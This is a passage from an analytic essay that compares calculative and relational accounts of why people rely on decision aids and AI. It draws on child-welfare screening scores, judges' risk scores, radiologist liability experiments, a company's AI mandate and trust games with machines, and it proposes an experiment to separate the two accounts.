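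A pilot may already feel answerable for every flight, so an experimenter can do little to increase that feeling. An internalised sense of accountability also looks more like a professional norm than a fear of consequences, which would favour the relational account. But the researchers noticed the link between feeling accountable and checking instruments only afterwards, and they couldn't assign pilots to feel that way. Careful pilots may be more likely both to check their instruments and to say they feel accountable.

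In earlier experiments, the researcher stayed in the room as an authority figure. Wilkins tried to create accountability without one. He had 40 people play a simulation with an automated partner. He told half of them to expect an interview and told the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in the scores they and their partner earned, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Expecting an interview may have affected people in a way that this question did not measure, or people may have played differently because they believed nobody would look at the results.

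The effect of accountability also depends on who is asking for an explanation. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know the audience. At work, people generally do know the audience. If the screener's supervisor chose the software and is proud of it, the easiest decision to defend is the one the software recommended.

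An employer can therefore get opposite results from two rules that both seem to hold screeners accountable. A screener has a reason to look carefully at the image if she may have to explain any of her decisions, but if she has to explain only her overrides, she has a reason to avoid overriding the aid.

### Child-welfare screeners and judges

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania required explanations only when workers overrode its child-welfare screening tool. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from administrative records. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the worker saw the label "mandatory screen-in" and needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate.

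In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the workers' decisions before and after the change. Workers had investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the label, and this rose to 71%. They still investigated about 45% of all reports, probably because the county lacked the resources to investigate more. The scores and the approval rule took effect together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

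More revealing evidence came from a technical fault that caused the system to miscalculate some of the model's inputs. Workers therefore sometimes saw the wrong score, and the researchers could later work out what it should have been.

| What the worker saw | Share of reports investigated |
| --- | --- |
| Any "mandatory" label | 66% |
| A "mandatory" label that appeared by mistake | 57% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
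| Any other score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Workers overrode a third of the "mandatory" labels, and they did so more often when the label was a mistake. They could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the original records. The researchers also credit the workers' training, since the workers had learned the job before the county introduced the scores. People hired later might be worse at spotting errors.

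Having to ask a supervisor evidently did not stop them. The screener's case shows why a penalty can discourage some overrides but not others. Without a penalty, she should search a bag the aid has passed if the image looks at least 0.47 times as likely to come from a threat as from a harmless bag. A penalty of 2 units per search raises that threshold to 1.4. She will then stop searching passed bags that look ordinary but still search those that look clearly suspicious.

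Agreeing with the corrected score doesn't prove that a worker was right, because the corrected score can also be wrong. It is reassuring, though, that when workers investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency accepted for services more than half of the families whose score should have been higher, and only 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues warn against treating adherence to the score as trust. A worker may believe the score and still decline to investigate, perhaps because the county investigated the same family a month ago. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an ethnography of a Wisconsin agency, describes staff who used algorithms under pressure from both legislation and their own organisation. Workers in that position have to consider more than a score's accuracy.

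Judges use risk scores too, mostly to decide whom to detain before trial. Reformers had expected the scores to cause a sharp and lasting fall in incarceration, but De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise later research showing that the fall was smaller or did not happen. The main explanation is that judges varied widely in how far they followed the recommendations. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges in whiter counties complied more, and that judges overrode scores of low or moderate risk more often for black defendants than for white ones.

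The accuracy of the scores can't explain this pattern unless the scores were less accurate for some defendants or left out relevant information that judges had. Fear of blame might explain some overrides of low scores. The public may blame a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but can seldom find out whether a detained person would have committed one. Fear of blame wouldn't explain why the overrides differed by race unless judges expected more blame for releasing black defendants.

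A simple fear of blame doesn't explain the evidence from Maryland either. People there sometimes made mistakes working out the recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh. A judge who wanted above all to avoid looking soft would have done the opposite.

### Blame for disagreeing with an AI

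Mock jurors blame a radiologist more for missing something that an AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had failed to see bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Participants sided with the person suing as follows:

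| What participants read | Sided against the radiologist |
| --- | --- |
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, with a figure for how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Almost 75% |

When the AI agreed with the radiologist, it did little to protect the radiologist unless jurors also learned about the AI's mistakes, and when it disagreed, it considerably damaged the radiologist's case. The share of the AI's all-clears that were wrong is the same kind of figure as the 0.2% of passed bags that hold a threat. Bernstein suspects that people tend to assume AI is always right. If so, seeing the figure may have reminded jurors that it isn't.

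A radiologist who expects extra blame for ignoring the software has a reason to act on findings she believes are false. A screener at a checkpoint has the same incentive. If a missed threat counts as a loss of 100 units, she can clear a flagged bag when the image looks about 36 times as likely to come from a harmless bag as from a threat. If the extra blame for ignoring a flag raises her loss to 150, the image has to look about 55 times as likely to come from a harmless bag, so she searches more flagged bags even though her opinion of the software has not improved.

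In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on the same research, says of radiologists, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He adds that patients then suffer anxiety and undergo unnecessary tests.

Penn State's article also reports a way to reduce the blame. In a study published in March 2026, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When she had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, almost 75% thought she had failed in her duty to the patient. When she had looked once before the AI's result and again afterwards, 53% thought so, although she reached the same wrong conclusion. A hospital that requires doctors to consult an AI can therefore change the doctors' legal risk by deciding when they consult it, but having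 them look at the scan first requires a second reading.

Treatment advice raises a further problem because an AI may recommend something other than standard care. Legal scholars feared that malpractice law would deter doctors from following such advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in the United States and Germany in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The later study included German physicians because German courts give great weight to court-appointed medical experts.

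Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice about her dose of chemotherapy. They then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale. All three groups rated accepting the advice as more reasonable than rejecting it when the AI recommended the standard dose, but gave the two decisions similar ratings when it recommended a nonstandard dose.

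That comparison mixes two things, since a doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose also departs from standard care. Sorting the same averages by the dose that the doctor actually gave separates them:

| Dose given | Who rated the decision | AI recommended this dose | AI recommended the other dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | American public | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Standard | German public | 5.24 | 4.94 |
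| Standard | German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | American public | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| Nonstandard | German public | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard | German physicians | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which must be a typo.) The AI's agreement raised Americans' ratings by 0.42 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Ratings were higher with the AI's agreement in every row, but the differences for German physicians on the standard dose and the German public on the nonstandard dose could easily be due to chance. So an AI's support can partly make up for a departure from standard care, at least in the judgment of Americans and German physicians.

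In all these studies, participants individually judged an imaginary doctor, without the arguments and deliberation of a real trial. The studies also measured blame rather than its effect on doctors. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In a European survey, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Some hospitals also keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a lawyer could discover years later that the radiologist disagreed with the AI. These legal concerns probably affect how often radiologists overrule an AI, but to test this, a study would have to vary their legal risk and observe their decisions.

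People can also be blamed for following an aid. When a system is much better than its user, she may contribute very little to the result. A manager may still overestimate her part and hold her responsible for an accident, even though she was right to trust the system. If she expects this, she may interfere with good advice to show that she was paying attention.

### AI mandates in software companies

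Some companies now treat the use of AI as part of the job. According to He and colleagues, Shopify expects all its staff to use it effectively, and Coinbase fired engineers who hadn't taken it up. The mid-sized software firm that He and colleagues studied set a target for output instead. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted per month. The firm paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit how much anyone used them.

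The researchers analysed the work of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company approached its target only in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the officer announced the mandate, but it rose by about 12% when a developer began to use AI and kept rising as that developer used it more. The main estimate was that by April 2026 AI had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level, though some other methods gave smaller and less certain effects.

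The researchers treat the mandate as the catalyst for the wave of adoption that followed the announcement, in which most developers took up Claude Code and it became the dominant tool. They couldn't isolate the mandate's direct effect because it applied to everyone from the same date. Of the 564 developers in the main analysis, 113 never used either of the two tools the researchers tracked, although some of them may have left before the tools arrived.

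Software that reviews code is closer to a decision aid than a coding tool is, because a coding tool does the work rather than advising on it. Before the company accepts a change, a colleague can read it and decide whether it is good enough, and an AI reviewer can comment on it. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

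| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The target was for output and did not require reviewers to rely on the AI. But it made independent checks harder to fit in, because every careful review now delayed a longer queue. The calculative account would predict this if checking took more effort and the reviewers' opinion of the AI stayed the same. Their opinion may also have improved, but the study didn't measure trust. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, which is mildly encouraging, but that measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet.

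Surveys find that most developers use AI. He et al. cite daily use of over 70% in 2026, and Google's DORA report put adoption at 90% in 2025. These numbers are hard to interpret as evidence of trust when some employers dismiss people who don't use the tools. A developer who uses AI every day because her manager counts her pull requests would give the same answer as one who uses it because she has usually found it reliable. To tell them apart, a survey would have to ask developers whether their employers require them to use AI, and whether they would keep using it if the requirement ended.

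## Whether one account can absorb the other

A developer who uses AI because her manager counts her output is still weighing gains and losses, and keeping her job is one of the gains. A defender of the calculative account can say something similar about most social influences on people who use aids. Reputation, endorsements and gossip are evidence about p, the chance that an aid's message is right. Penalties, blame and colleagues' approval belong in G and L, the user's possible gain and loss. On this view, social influences shape the values of p, G and L, and the user acts on the result. If that is correct, the relational account explains how users arrive at those values, and the two accounts don't really conflict.

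### Learning from colleagues

Guo, Yang and Shi's model in *Enabling Team of Teams* shows how the reduction could work for reputation. It extends the counting model, with its totals for successes (α) and failures (β), to teams of several people and several robots. A person's own experience still adds to these totals, but so does what she learns from teammates, which is why the model is called trust inference and propagation.

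In *TIP* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, the second-hand part works roughly as follows. Suppose a screener hears how much a colleague trusts the software. If the colleague trusts it more than she does, α rises by

w × c × (colleague's trust − her own trust)

where c is how much she trusts the colleague and w is the weight she gives to good reports. If the colleague trusts the software less than she does, β rises in the same way, with a separate weight for bad reports.

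For example, a screener with totals of 4 and 2 has a trust of 0.67. If w is 5, a colleague whose trust is 0.9 raises the screener's trust to 0.71 when c is 0.8, but only to 0.68 when c is 0.2.

In a test on 15 pairs of people who each carried out a search and detection task with two drones, the model fitted the trust ratings better than a version that used only direct experience. Some improvement was inevitable, because the comparison used the same data as the fitting, and the larger model can copy the smaller one by setting the weights on hearsay to zero. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes the model with hearsay as the first mathematical framework for teams of this kind.

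The formula is less purely calculative than it looks. If the colleague repeats her opinion twice more, the screener's trust rises from 0.71 to 0.74 and then to 0.76, although the screener has learned nothing new. Someone who treated the opinion as evidence would count it once. If the colleague's trust equals the screener's, the screener's trust stays the same, although independent agreement ought to make her more certain. A relational theorist could reasonably read the formula as describing two people gradually coming to share an attitude.

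The formula also doesn't separate respect for a colleague's knowledge from friendship, since c could reflect either. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) examines how trust in autonomous systems spreads between friends and between strangers. But a difference between the two wouldn't by itself show which of these c reflects, since people usually know more about their friends' judgement than about a stranger's.

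### A calculation that fits everything

The other half of the reduction treats approval as a payoff. Let A be the value that a user places on being seen to follow the aid, whether or not the aid turns out to be right. Coleman's condition becomes

pG + A > (1 − p)L

Nobody can observe A, the value the screener places on approval. In the override example, a penalty of 1.14 units was just enough to make her leave a passed bag shut. If she leaves it shut without any penalty, a defender of the calculative account can infer that approval is worth more than 1.14 units to her, and if she searches it, that approval is worth less. The theory is compatible with both choices, so neither supports it. Craswell's "as if" reading is especially vulnerable to this objection because it lets the analyst disregard what people were thinking.

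In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe the same habit in economics. When people's expectations fail to predict their choices, theorists often conclude that people must have preferred whatever they chose.

Researchers can make the reduction testable again by measuring the payoff separately, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did for explanations, and checking whether it predicts the choice. They can also look for a social cue that carries no information about accuracy and no reward or punishment. If the cue still changes what people do, neither p nor any outside payoff can explain the change.

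### Betrayal and obligation between people

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Trust, Risk and Betrayal*, measured a social payoff separately. They asked participants how likely a good outcome had to be before they would give up a sure payment. In one version another person decided the outcome, and in the other it was random. The experimenters fixed the real probability in advance, and participants took the risk only if that probability met their minimum, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

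People demanded a higher probability of a good outcome before taking a risk when the outcome depended on another person rather than on chance. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found the same general pattern, which they call betrayal aversion, in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States.

The calculative account can fairly absorb this result. The minimum probability a person will accept is L/(G + L), where G is her potential gain and L her potential loss, and doesn't depend on how trustworthy she thinks the other party is. If she would accept a 40% chance from a machine but demands 50% from a person, the risk of betrayal has raised L from two thirds of G to all of it. A researcher could then use the new value of L to predict her choices elsewhere.

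Betrayal aversion should make people more willing to rely on a scanner than on an equally accurate human adviser, as long as they see the scanner's errors as bad luck. But Dzindolet and colleagues found that people unjustifiably rejected automated aids more often than human ones, so something else must explain why people underuse automated aids.

Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer's own experiments are harder to absorb. A participant could keep $5 or give it to an anonymous partner, which increased it to $20. The partner then either returned $10 or kept it all.

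| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average estimate of the chance that the partner would return money | 45% | 59% |
| Average minimum chance needed to bet $5 on winning $10 | 62% | 75% |
| Should have trusted, by their own answers | 30% | 30% |
| Did trust | 64% | 56% |
| Partners who chose to return money | 79% | 90% |

About twice as many people trusted as their stated probabilities justified. People may not state their minimum probabilities accurately, but another experiment avoided this problem by comparing choices. When participants knew the partner had to flip a coin instead of deciding freely, the share who trusted fell from 67% to 44%, although the odds of getting money back were slightly better.

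Dunning and colleagues explain this by a norm against questioning someone's character. Keeping the $5 implies that the partner is dishonest, but it insults nobody when a coin flip decides the outcome, and participants did rate it as less rude in that case. Fear of disapproval doesn't seem to be the reason, because people trusted no less when their decision was completely private. Generosity doesn't seem to be the reason either, since people were no keener to bet on a coin flip when a win also paid a stranger.

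This is close to the kind of cue that the reduction can't handle. Its defenders can still count guilt as a payoff, and Dunning and colleagues allow that people may get some utility from the act of trusting itself. But Dunning and colleagues prefer to call trusting an obligation, partly because 41% of those who trusted in one set of studies said they didn't want to or were ambivalent. This reluctance isn't decisive, because people also pay for things they don't want, such as parking. To show that guilt works like a payoff, someone would have to measure how much people would pay to avoid it, then show that they stop trusting when trusting costs more than that.

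In one kind of experiment, people demand better odds from a person than from chance, but in another they trust a person more readily than a coin. One possible reason for the difference is that people in the first kind only name a minimum probability, which doesn't reject anyone and so doesn't insult them. Dunning and colleagues also found that people expect to feel betrayed if their partner keeps the money, but how strongly they expect to feel this doesn't predict whether they trust.

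### Trust games with machines

If people trust each other partly out of politeness, they should trust a machine less than a person who is equally likely to repay them, because a machine has no character to insult.

Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018), in *Trust in Humans and Robots*, tested this with 387 participants, mostly students. An investor could send any part of $10 to a trustee, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. The trustee was a person, a robot, or a robot whose earnings went to a person who made no decisions. The robots chose at random from the amounts that real people had returned after the same investment, and the investors knew this. In the table, 1 means a perfect relationship and 0 means none.

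| | Person | Robot alone | Robot playing for a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average investment | $6.01 | $6.11 | $6.18 |
| Link between investing less and feeling guilty | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Link between getting more back and feeling grateful | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

Investments were almost the same, as the calculative account predicts when p is the same. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of much more than a dollar between the person and the lone robot. If the coin flip's effect had carried over to robots, with 23% of investors switching from everything to nothing, the average investment would have fallen by $2.30.

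Investors' feelings were different, though. They felt guilty about investing little only when it left a person worse off. Schniter and colleagues suggest that this could matter in later rounds, because people may forgive a robot more quickly if it makes them less angry. Their participants played only once, so the experiment couldn't test this.

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with economic games. In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or take a chance on the second player, who then chose between 70 points each and 100 for herself alone. The first player stood to gain 40 points or lose 30, so he should have taken the chance if the probability of her choosing 70 each was above 43%.

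First players trusted a person 74% of the time and an AI 78% of the time, and they expected nearly the same of both. Of the second players, 75% shared the points after a person had trusted them, but only 34% shared after an AI had. In another game, people who exploited a kind AI felt less guilty than those who exploited a kind person.

The second player already knows what her partner has done, so her choice doesn't involve trust. Her choice shows that people feel fewer obligations to machines. This is a relational finding, but it concerns how people treat a machine rather than whether they rely on it. Screeners have few chances to exploit software, and the nearest equivalent may be failing to give an adaptive aid the feedback it needs.

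The published counts for first players also bear on Dunning and colleagues' theory. Among those who predicted that their partner would let them down, 23 out of 43 still took a chance on a person, and 31 out of 46 did so on an AI. Some may have put p between 43% and 50%, in which case they calculated correctly. If the others trusted more than their expectations justified, politeness can't fully explain it, because they did so at least as often with an AI.

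Other games have given mixed results. Wu, Linder and colleagues (2016) found that people cooperated with robots and humans at similar rates but came to trust the robots more completely. In *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), people trusted opponents called "jdrx894" more than opponents called "Michael". The name had no effect on the payoffs, but players may have taken a machine-like name as a sign that the opponent would follow fixed rules, which would make the name evidence about p.

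### Is using an aid like playing a trust game?

Investing in a trust game and relying on baggage-screening software both involve giving up a safer option for a riskier one, so Coleman's condition applies to both. But a partner in a trust game gains by letting the investor down, whereas the software gains nothing by missing a knife. The investor can usually rely only on her opinion of the partner, while the screener can look at the image. Most of these games also last one round, so players can't learn from a partner's past behavior.

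Trust games are therefore a good way to find out whether the kind of partner matters when the odds are the same, but a poor guide to how much weight people give an aid's message compared with their own judgement. Experiments on accurate aids found the largest mistakes in that weighting.

They also leave out the people around the aid. A screener who overrules the software can't insult it, but she may feel that she is insulting the engineer who vouched for it. Dunning and colleagues mention a related effect in financial advice. When advisers disclose a conflict of interest, clients can find it harder to reject their advice, because rejecting it would imply that the adviser is insincere. For the same reason, a screener might find it harder to ignore the software when a trainer who has admitted its flaws is in the room.

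### Calculation as one kind of relation

A relational theorist can also try to absorb the calculative account by arguing that social norms determine when people weigh gains and losses. In some relationships, people expect each other to do so. A buyer and seller may bargain over every cent, but friends who did the same would seem cold.

Dunning and colleagues describe some direct evidence for this from a then-unpublished manuscript. They gave students a trust game and a version of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. In the trust game, the partner responded to the student's choice, while in the dilemma both chose at the same time. In two studies, 63% and 56% of students trusted their partner in the trust game, but only 31% and 36% cooperated in the dilemma. Students expected slightly less cooperation in the dilemma, but this explained only part of the gap.

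Other people compared the instructions with everyday situations. The dilemma reminded them of poker and roulette, while the trust game reminded them of doing a favour or helping a colleague. Participants also took "should" to mean being logical and objective for a coin flip, but polite and considerate in the trust game.

So the way people understand a situation can determine how much they calculate. But this absorbs the calculative account only partly. Even under a norm of weighing the odds, a screener still needs p, G and L to decide whether to open the bag. The absorption can also become as empty as the reduction. If a theorist calls a situation "calculative" whenever people turn out to follow the odds, and "social" whenever they don't, no result could count against the theory. She has to classify the situation before seeing what people do, as in the comparisons with poker and favours.

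But following a norm may also be a good bet. In the $5 game, trusting returned an average of $7.90 or $9.00, because partners were much more honest than participants expected. Dunning and colleagues suggest that a community can be rational in this way even if its members don't know why they follow its norms. A checkpoint might similarly benefit from a custom of deferring to good software, as long as somebody checks that the software is still good.

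### Analytic, analogical and affective trust

Lee and See combine the two accounts instead of reducing one to the other. They think people form trust through three processes that influence one another.

In the analytic process, a person reasons from evidence, for example by estimating probabilities from experience. Lee and See think this process is a useful guide to how much trust is justified, but that using it to describe how trust develops overstates people's mental capacity. Experts seldom consciously calculate or compare every option.

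The analogical process takes less effort. A screener puts the software into a category, such as certified equipment or things her colleagues recommend, and trusts it as much as she trusts that category. This usually works well enough, but her trust may collapse if the category turns out to be wrong or the situation is abnormal.

Trust also involves emotion. A screener feels uneasy when the software surprises her and at ease when it does what she expected. Lee and See consider emotion the core of trust's influence on behaviour and think emotion affects analysis more than the reverse.

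The evidence doesn't support assigning the analytic process to the calculative account and the other two to the relational one. Lee and See describe a gambling experiment in which healthy people showed a physical stress response before risky choices, and began to avoid those choices before they consciously recognised the risk. Patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion performed much worse, although such patients can still reason. Here emotion helped people follow the odds, which supports the behavioural reading of the calculative account but contradicts the conscious one. Analysis can also inform a relationship, as when a person carefully works out what her supervisor wants.

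The three processes describe how people come to trust an aid, while the two accounts disagree about what that trust responds to. Lee and See's model can therefore be correct without settling the dispute. The model is also flexible, since a researcher can attribute almost any result to one of the processes, but it makes a firmer prediction about limited attention. If analysis needs mental capacity that rules and feelings don't, a busy screener should respond less to the odds and more to habit, reputation and mood.

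### An experiment to separate the accounts

The following design and predictions are the author's own. The design is meant to keep an aid's known accuracy the same while changing the stakes and the social situation.

Participants would screen X-ray images with software that flags 90% of threats and 5% of harmless bags. They would read these figures, practise on bags that match them exactly, and pass a short quiz. For each bag, they would decide alone, see the software's message and decide again. The experimenter would vary three things:

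- **Stakes.** A missed threat costs either 100 or 1,000 times as much as a search.
- **Instruction.** Half of the participants receive the message "Please follow the software." They watch a computer choose at random who gets it, and they know that ignoring it won't affect their pay.
- **Observation.** Either a supervisor sees each person's choices and discusses them with her afterwards, or nobody can connect the choices to her.

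Participants would rate their trust in the software and estimate how often it is right when it flags something and when it doesn't, with a bonus for accurate estimates. Reliance would be the share of disagreements in which they switch to the software's answer. They would also say how many points they would give up to keep their choices private. If people who received the instruction would give up more points than people who didn't, the difference would roughly measure the disapproval they expect if they disobey.

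| Change | Calculation from points alone | Calculation that includes approval | Relational account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher stakes | Less reliance on the software's silence | Less reliance on the software's silence | A smaller fall among people who received the instruction |
| Instruction in private | No change in reliance | No change in reliance | More reliance |
| Instruction under observation | No change in reliance | More reliance, by the amount that the price of disapproval implies | More reliance than that price implies |
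| Trust ratings | No change | No change | Could rise with the instruction, unless people obey without trusting |

The estimates of accuracy should stay the same throughout. If they rise among people who received the instruction, those people took it as information despite the random draw, and the experiment has not isolated the social effect. Observation may also make people generally more careful, so observed people who received the instruction should be compared with observed people who did not.

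Testing the instruction in private would be most informative. If it increased reliance without changing people's estimates of the aid's accuracy, neither evidence nor outside sanctions could explain the increase. If reliance rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a comparison of about 100 people who receive the instruction with 100 who don't would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

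A defender of the reduction would probably reply that disobeying makes people feel guilty. A follow-up study could test that by multiplying every payoff by ten, including the loss from each search. Suppose a missed threat counts as a loss of 1,000 units and guilt adds a loss of 1 unit to each search of a passed bag. The guilt then raises the likelihood ratio the screener needs before she searches from 0.47 to 0.93. With payoffs ten times as large, the same guilt raises it only to 0.51, so the instruction should lose most of its effect. If the instruction kept its full effect, a fixed amount of guilt couldn't be the explanation.

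Finding no effect in private would be less informative, because a random message from a stranger has little authority, and students who come for an hour have no role or colleagues to be loyal to. A study of working screeners who received the instruction from their own supervisor would test the relational account more fairly, but they would be much harder to convince that the instruction contained no information about the software.
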